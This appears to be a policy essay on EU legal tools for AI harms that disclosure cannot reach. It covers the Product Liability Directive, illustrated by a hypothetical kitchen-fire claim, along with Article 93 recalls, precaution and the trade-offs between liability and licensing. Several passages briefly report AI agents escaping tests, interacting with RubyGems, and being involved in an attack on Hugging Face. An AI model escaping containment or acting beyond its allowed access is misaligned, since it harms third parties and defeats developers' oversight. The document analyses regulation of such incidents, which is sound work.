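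Regulators should be careful about using the number of reported incidents to measure safety, because it also depends on how many incidents go unreported. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen in one year and developers report 10 of them. The next year only 60 happen, but whistleblowers and better monitoring raise the reporting rate to 50%, so the regulator receives 30 reports, three times as many as before, even though incidents fell by 40%. To tell whether a rise in reports comes from more incidents or better reporting, inspectors could read a random sample of each developer's internal logs every year and count the incidents that the developer should have reported but didn't.

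## Legal tools for what disclosure cannot reach

Suppose a company sells a home assistant that uses a language model to control household appliances. The company truthfully reports that the assistant sometimes turns on the stove in an empty kitchen, and an inspector confirms the report. The company has met its transparency duty, but the victims of any resulting fire still need a right to compensation, and someone needs the power to take the product off the market to prevent more fires.

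### The case against relying on transparency

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). One is that people may see how a system treats them but have no power to change it. Transparency can also hurt people it should help. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025) recounts their example of disclosure that exposes how marginalised people resist those in power. For instance, if a delivery company published its riders' data, managers might see how riders avoid unfair penalties and could then stop them from doing so.

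These are good reasons to combine disclosure with other powers and to limit who sees what. But a court or regulator with the power to act still needs evidence, and the fire victim's lawyer would start with the company's own report.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object that the company decides what outsiders see. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders get the original records, from explanation, in which the company describes what it keeps hidden and nobody checks the description. Their main example is a Dutch tax authority algorithm that helped assess claims for childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who were wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs.

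Busuioc and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act. The final Act lets the European Commission demand documents and test models, which answers part of their objection, although the public still mostly gets summaries written by developers. They propose more disclosure, because journalists, lawyers and campaigners can act on original records for people who can't. If nobody acts on the records, they blame weak oversight rather than transparency. Their preference for original records works well for test logs, contracts and minutes, but badly for a model's weights, which nobody can read.

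Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that opacity is a defect even when a system's decisions are correct. An accurate decision looks arbitrary when it comes without reasons. Power is legitimate, in Abiri's sense, when the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. Research on courts and police suggests that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow.

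Abiri suggests that, instead of explaining every output, a company could publish stable principles on what its model should and shouldn't do, send a short letter with reasons after each important decision, and offer a review to anyone who disagrees. The first two are disclosures, and the third works only if the reviewer can see the records and change the result. The power to change the result matters because a lender can write a persuasive letter about an unfair decision, and an applicant who is persuaded by it is no better off. Abiri adds that good procedures can't give a private company the authority to set rules for the public, which is an argument for binding law.

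### Liability without an explanation

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe three legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that somebody was careless or meant to do harm. Under strict liability, a person who uses a dangerous object or carries out a risky activity pays if that risk leads to harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Opaque models make it hard to prove either carelessness or a defect.

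The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes product liability claims easier. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and in five situations it presumes part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

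| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

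The company can try to rebut each presumption. The directive's recitals, its introductory notes, apply the presumption in the last row directly to opaque models. A claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove this, explain the AI system's characteristics or show how they make the causal link harder to establish.

### A claim over a kitchen fire

Suppose the home assistant goes on sale in February 2027. A customer messages it from the train, asking it to warm the kitchen before she gets home. It turns on the stove, where she has left a cloth. The fire destroys €20,000 worth of furniture, and she breathes in smoke and loses €3,000 in wages while she recovers. She can claim for the furniture and the lost wages, but not for a laptop she used only for work, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

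She can sue the company that sold the assistant under its own name. If the language model made the assistant defective, she can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component, and recover the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer.

Her message and the fire brigade's report make the claim plausible, so the court orders the seller to produce its logs, its test results and any reports of similar fires. The court can also order the seller to compile documents from its records. It can restrict who sees trade secrets, but secrecy alone doesn't end the claim.

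Suppose the log records that the assistant turned on the stove two minutes after the claimant's message. Her expert sends the same message to the same version 1,000 times, and the assistant turns on the stove in 30 of those runs. Nobody can explain why, but the court can still find a defect. The legal test is whether the product offers the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and people can expect an assistant not to use the stove to heat an empty kitchen. A fire is typical of that defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused the fire.

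Suppose the log has a gap, the seller has already deleted that version of the model, and the stove's own switch might have failed. Investigators find 15 similar fires with a known cause, and the assistant started 12 of them. That suggests roughly an 80% chance that it started this one too. The claim could still fail in a country whose courts normally require near certainty. But under the directive, the court can decide that proof is excessively difficult and that the assistant is a likely cause, and then presume the rest. The directive doesn't give a percentage for "likely", so courts may disagree about weaker cases. If the law required the assistant to keep a log and it had no way to do so, the court would presume the defect for that reason alone.

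The seller's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The court would judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the seller knew. Selling an opaque model doesn't automatically qualify the seller for this defence, because a fault can be easy to discover even when nobody can explain it. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 tests with that message would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The defence would be much stronger for a failure that occurs once in a million messages. Member states can remove the defence for certain kinds of product if they justify doing so.

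A warning in the app that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't protect the seller. According to the recitals, a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. It also can't exclude liability in its terms of service. But the court could reduce the customer's compensation if she had carelessly failed to install an update that would have fixed the fault.

### Where liability runs out

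The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on another law. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses their money. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their agents cause.

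The rules also allow only people to claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used them against OpenAI after the July attack, even if they had already applied. OpenAI could also have argued that it had never put the main model on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori raises another possible defence, that a product left its maker's control against the maker's will. The recitals describe this defence as covering cases where another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. An AI agent is not a person, so a developer whose own agents escaped would have trouble using this defence.

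A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps by helping any type of victim bring fault-based claims for any type of damage. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. National fault law still applies.

National governments also have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own law, and not all are on time. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so Austrian claimants may have to wait for the new presumptions.

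Even a perfect liability law gives a developer too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer worth €10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing €100 billion in damage. The expected harm is €1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is €100 million, so liability provides a tenth of the incentive it should. Compensation also comes too late for people who have died.

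### Permission before release and restriction afterwards

A government can deal with that kind of risk by requiring a licence before release, or by taking a model off the market when a danger appears. The main difference is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one dangerous answer in 1,000 requests, and 1,000 tests produce none. As with the scam emails, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the limit. The tests therefore prove neither that the model is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous, so it would stay off the market if the developer needed a licence, and stay on if the regulator had to justify a withdrawal. Evidence about opaque models is often inconclusive, so the burden of proof will decide many cases.

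The EU doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models, but the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one "where necessary and appropriate", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. It may talk to the developer first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The Commission must also give reasons for acting, because a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives developers procedural rights, including those under the EU's general rules on product checks.

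These legal tools don't require anyone to explain the model. Evidence that the model helps users attack hospitals in 5% of tests could be enough. Lawmakers can also ban certain outputs directly. In July, the EU banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a model recall on 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. A recall would work well on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access for everyone in the EU. It would do little about stolen weights or an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

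A developer could also comply without removing the danger. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can shut down one model and announce that it now uses another. If the same training methods produced both, the second may have the same fault. Pandit suggests that regulators specify alternatives they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

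Models still in testing are the hardest case. The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Gori replies that the Act is designed for products put on the market, so it's unclear how its powers apply to a model that nobody can buy. The Commission could well be right about the duty to manage risks but still be unable to order a recall, because the model isn't on the market.

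To restrict a model after an incident, a regulator also has to know that the incident happened, so this power depends directly on disclosure. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

### Treating a model as "artificially created nature"

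Withdrawal under Article 93 needs some evidence that the model is dangerous. Nakao, a researcher at Fujitsu and the University of Tokyo, asks what society should do if making generative AI transparent proves impossible in principle. One option is to prohibit it, at least in public or high-risk decisions, since nobody could answer for the results. People might use it secretly, but Nakao thinks a ban would still have some effect.

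The other option is to keep using it, as people use natural processes they don't fully understand. Nakao calls such a system "artificially created nature" and proposes governing it by the precautionary principle, which supports protective measures against a possible serious harm before science has established the cause. Nakao's two examples involve quite different rules:

- If people living near a chemical plant fall ill, the plant should stop at once, even though nobody has shown that it is responsible. The trigger is a sign of harm, which the authority has to identify.
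- A company may not sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe. The trigger is the product's novelty, and the company bears the burden of proof.

Nakao doesn't choose between them for generative AI, because society has not agreed on how much risk to accept. Rules for individual uses don't settle that question, since each one covers only part of the technology's risk. Nuclear power has rules for individual uses and also basic agreements on how to manage the technology and its waste. Nakao proposes citizens' juries, consensus conferences and online forums to work towards similar agreements on AI.

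The comparison with nature helps regulators focus on what they can observe. Engineers use records of past floods to design flood defences, without predicting every drop of rain. But unlike a river, a model has a developer who chose its training data, profits from it and can usually switch it off. The developer shouldn't be able to treat harm from the model as a natural disaster for which nobody has to pay. Models also change faster than rivers, so the record of an old version may be a poor guide to a new one.

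A citizens' jury could reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable, but it couldn't measure the risk. Without a clear trigger, an authority could use precaution to justify almost any ban. A workable rule might let the authority suspend a model for 60 days when several independent reports link it to serious injuries, and require new evidence to extend the suspension. This is closer to how chemical plants are regulated than to how medicines are, and it suits a product already in wide use.

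### Cost, delay and what regulators don't know

The EU's lawmakers disagree about whether to add to these tools. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

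Liability often costs less than its opponents suggest, because it shifts losses that victims would otherwise bear. If one home assistant in 10,000 causes a €23,000 fire each year, compensation adds €2.30 a year to the cost of each assistant. Insurers can price that risk, but they would struggle to price a harm that has never happened and could bankrupt them. The directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on costs, benefits and whether companies can get insurance.

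The objection about delay is strongest against licensing. Suppose a medical model would prevent 20 deaths a month, and a review takes six months. The delay would lead to 120 deaths. If the review has a 1% chance of stopping a fault that would kill 5,000 people, it prevents 50 deaths on average. At 5%, it prevents 250. The regulator would have to know whether the chance is above 2.4%, the point where the review prevents more deaths than the delay causes, and nobody knows that for a new kind of model.

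Withdrawing a model can also harm a hospital or small company that depends on it. Cornelißen cites US blocks on two Anthropic models in June and advises developers to build products that can easily switch to another model.

Of the three tools, liability requires the least knowledge from regulators, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use its own, better information. Licensing and withdrawal require the most, and the AI Office has few staff to evaluate models. Precaution lets a regulator act on weak evidence, which makes it more likely to restrict something harmless or allow something harmful. A regulator that knows little should therefore start with measures it can reverse, such as limiting what an agent can access, and state what evidence would lead it to lift them.

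### Matching the tool to the harm

In the table, "liability" includes contract, discrimination and copyright claims as well as product liability. The last column lists what the developer or deployer has to disclose for the main tool to work.

| Harm | Main tool | Reason | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone mistakes a chatbot for a person | Disclosure | A notice supplies the missing fact | The notice itself |
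| Sexual deepfakes | Restriction | A label doesn't undo the harm | Tests of what the system will generate |
| Unfair hiring or lending | Audit and liability | The pattern appears only across many decisions | Decision records and the version used |
| Injury or damage to a home | Liability | The victim, the loss and the company are easy to identify | Logs, test results and similar incidents |
| Money lost through an AI agent | Liability, under contract or fault law | The Product Liability Directive excludes purely financial loss | The agent's instructions and a log of its actions |
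| Unlicensed use of books | Disclosure and liability | Authors can't sue over copying they can't discover | A search of the training data |
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Audit before release, then restriction | The damage could exceed what the developer can pay | Full test records, for the regulator only |
| Theft of a model's weights | Audit of security before any theft | Nobody can recall a stolen copy | Access records and prompt reports of breaches |
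| Agents that escape during in-house tests | Audit and restrictions on testing, with liability for damage | There may be no product on the market to withdraw | Incident reports and a working copy of the model |
| Signs of serious harm with no known cause | Temporary restriction and audit | An explanation could take years or never come | Incident data from several developers |
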